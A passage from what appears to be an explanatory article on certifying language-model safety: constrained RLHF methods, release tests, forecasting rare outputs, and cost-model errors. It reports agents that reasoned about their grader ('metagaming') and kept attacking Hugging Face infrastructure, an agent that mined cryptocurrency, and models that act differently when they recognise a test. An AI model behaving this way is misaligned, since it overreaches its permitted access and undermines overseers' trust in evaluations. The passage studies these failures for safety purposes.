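| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

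Safe RLHF easily met the average constraint on Llama3.2-3B, yet the cost model classified almost a quarter of the answers as harmful. RePO reduced that share by nearly two-thirds and slightly improved the helpfulness score. Both shares are still far above a violation limit of 1%. GPT-4 rated many more answers as harmful than the cost model did, though on partly different prompts.

RePO's theoretical goal is that no answer is ever harmful. Ordinary sampling cannot achieve this, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Deployment safety, with a small positive δ, is a more realistic requirement.

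Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept the average constraint but replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximise R(π) − λ max(C(π) − d, 0).

They state that the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least Rmax/ε, where Rmax is the largest absolute reward. They argue that the best policy would incur the penalty only if the extra reward were at least as large. But if rewards can be negative as well as positive, the extra reward can be as large as 2Rmax, so λ must be at least 2Rmax/ε. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 200.

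The result applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed λ without calculating it from Rmax. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average, not for each answer. But their cost model scores each answer between 0 and 1, so safe answers cannot have negative costs. If these scores were accurate probabilities of harm, their average would equal the violation probability, and d would serve as δ.

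Human evaluators preferred the method's answers to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a release test. Their Seldonian algorithm, HC-RLHF, trains the model with a deliberately strict cost limit, then tests whether an upper confidence limit on the average cost over held-out prompts is low enough.

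With α = 0.1, the resulting model met the limit in all 30 repetitions on a small model. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, just under the 10% that α allows. In a separate experiment with only one run at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The test certifies only the average cost, so it does not limit how many answers are harmful. Depending on the model, the cost model still rated about 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's answers as unsafe. A developer who needs deployment safety should count harmful answers and apply the binomial test.

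Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and balance helpfulness against harm while it generates text, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes. The release test then has to include this procedure and its settings.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model that violates the limit with a probability of one in a million will do so about 1,000 times in a billion answers. Certifying that rate with the binomial test takes about three million answers without a violation, and someone has to judge them all. A test with 4,000 prompts, the number Chittepu and colleagues held out in their experiment with five limits, has a 67% chance of missing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

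Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a forecasting method in 2025 that needs far fewer queries. For each test query, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in a single answer to that query. If the behaviour is producing a specific text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, so they can measure a chance of one in a billion without generating a billion answers.

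They found that the highest elicitation probability, p, rises predictably with the number of queries. −ln(−ln p) increases roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. If the highest value is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000, extending the line gives the following forecast.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
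| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The behaviour would probably not appear in a test where the model answered each of the first 1,000 queries once. But a user who found the worst of a million queries and repeated it 50 times would have about a 97% chance of seeing it. In practice, the researchers fit the line to several of the highest values. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

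A forecast is weaker than a confidence limit because it relies on the pattern continuing. It can also miss kinds of queries that were not in the test, such as those that use a new method of attack.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two other ways to estimate the probability of a rare output on small language models. One searched for inputs that produce the output and corrected for the search with importance sampling. The other extrapolated from the model's scores for possible next tokens. Both were more accurate than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

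### Tests that differ from use

For a language model, the uncertainty set U might include other languages, unfamiliar topics, new tools and deliberate attacks. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use. Users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and prompts that were rare in training may become common. If 0.1% of test prompts are attacks, 20% of attacks succeed, and other prompts cause no harm, the violation probability is 0.02%. If an attack method then spreads online and attacks rise to 5% of prompts, the violation probability rises to 1%.

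A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A test under one configuration may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model behaves under another.

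Another problem arises if the model can tell that it is being tested. During the July evaluations, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for the evaluation and reasoned about how it would grade them, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. Many of the agents believed that the grader also checked how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

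Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of test episodes and never mistakes real use for a test. If its violation probability is p₁ when it recognises a test and p₂ otherwise, the measured rate will be about

q p₁ + (1 − q) p₂,

while the rate in use is p₂. With q = 0.9, p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1%, the test measures 0.1%. If 10 of 10,000 test episodes contain a violation, the 95% upper limit is 0.17%, about a sixth of the true rate. Running more episodes only makes the wrong estimate more precise. If the model recognises every test, the developer may see no violations at all.

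A certificate can still be correct if the model recognises tests, because the model may behave the same way in tests and in real use. Developers can check this by comparing violation rates between episodes where the model's reasoning mentions a test and episodes where it doesn't, but this comparison misses any recognition that the model does not write down. Test tasks based on records of real use are harder to recognise. Random checks after release measure the model's behaviour in real use directly, but only after users have been exposed to it.

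### Learned goals and the stakes of a decision

In 2019 and 2020, the researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated what research on safe exploration contributes to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

Hubinger distinguished exploration across episodes, which the training algorithm encourages so that it can learn, from exploration within an episode, which helps the agent complete its current task. Hubinger thought existing research mainly tried to make exploration across episodes less harmful. But an agent may have learned the wrong goal, and exploring in pursuit of that goal would not correct the error. For example, an agent that trained in mazes with a green arrow at the exit may have learned to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow elsewhere, exploration helps it find the arrow but gives it no reason to check whether the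 exit was the real goal.

Shah replied that in machine learning, safe exploration normally means that the agent makes no harmful mistakes, even by accident. An engineer outside the system decides what counts as a mistake, which works well for a car that must learn to drive without crashing. Shah agreed that this definition makes little sense for very powerful AI systems, but thought that preventing accidents and preventing an agent from deliberately deceiving people are almost unrelated problems that should not share a name.

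Both positions are consistent with the formal requirements, which limit measured cost regardless of its cause. A limit on unauthorised network connections applies whether an agent makes them by mistake or deliberately. But the cause matters when behaviour depends on the situation. An agent with the wrong goal could stay within its budget throughout training and testing, then exceed it after release when it has more opportunity.

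In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished *low-stakes* from *high-stakes* settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions don't matter much, so the developer only needs good average performance over a long period. The developer can keep checking the model's behaviour in use and retrain it when problems appear. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do serious or irreversible harm before any retraining takes effect.

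Suppose a model receives a million queries a day and gives a bad answer to 0.1% of them. If correcting it takes a week, it gives 7,000 bad answers before it is fixed. This may be acceptable if they are poor restaurant recommendations, but not if each one deletes a company's records. A bound on total harm during learning may be enough for the recommendations, but for the deletions the developer needs training safety from the first episode and a strict deployment limit before release.

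Christiano used the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of specifying what counts as good behaviour. The developer still has to solve this problem even if retraining can correct for every change in conditions.

### When the cost misses the harm

All three requirements depend on a cost function that captures the harm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) criticises much of safe reinforcement learning for assuming perfectly known constraints, and proposes learning constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. Learned constraints may still miss a harm unlike any of the examples. ROME's developers, for instance, had not anticipated that the agent would mine cryptocurrency.

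Cost models also make mistakes about familiar harms. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model was too sensitive to certain words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer advised calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this answer as unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while their own model gave it 0.05. They also warn that harmful answers without such words can go undetected.

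Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to learning from comparisons. When both answers are harmless, the cost model must still give one a higher cost, which can push that answer over the limit. Five answers to the same prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They therefore trained their cost model on labels alone, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

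Training can make the cost model's remaining errors more important. Suppose 10% of a language model's answers are harmful and the cost model detects 90% of them. If training removes every harmful answer that the cost model detects and changes nothing else, the measured violation rate falls from 9% to zero, but the true rate is still about 1%, or about 10 million harmful answers over a billion queries. Further tests with the same cost model would not find them, so the developer needs people to judge a random sample of answers, including ones the cost model rated as safe.
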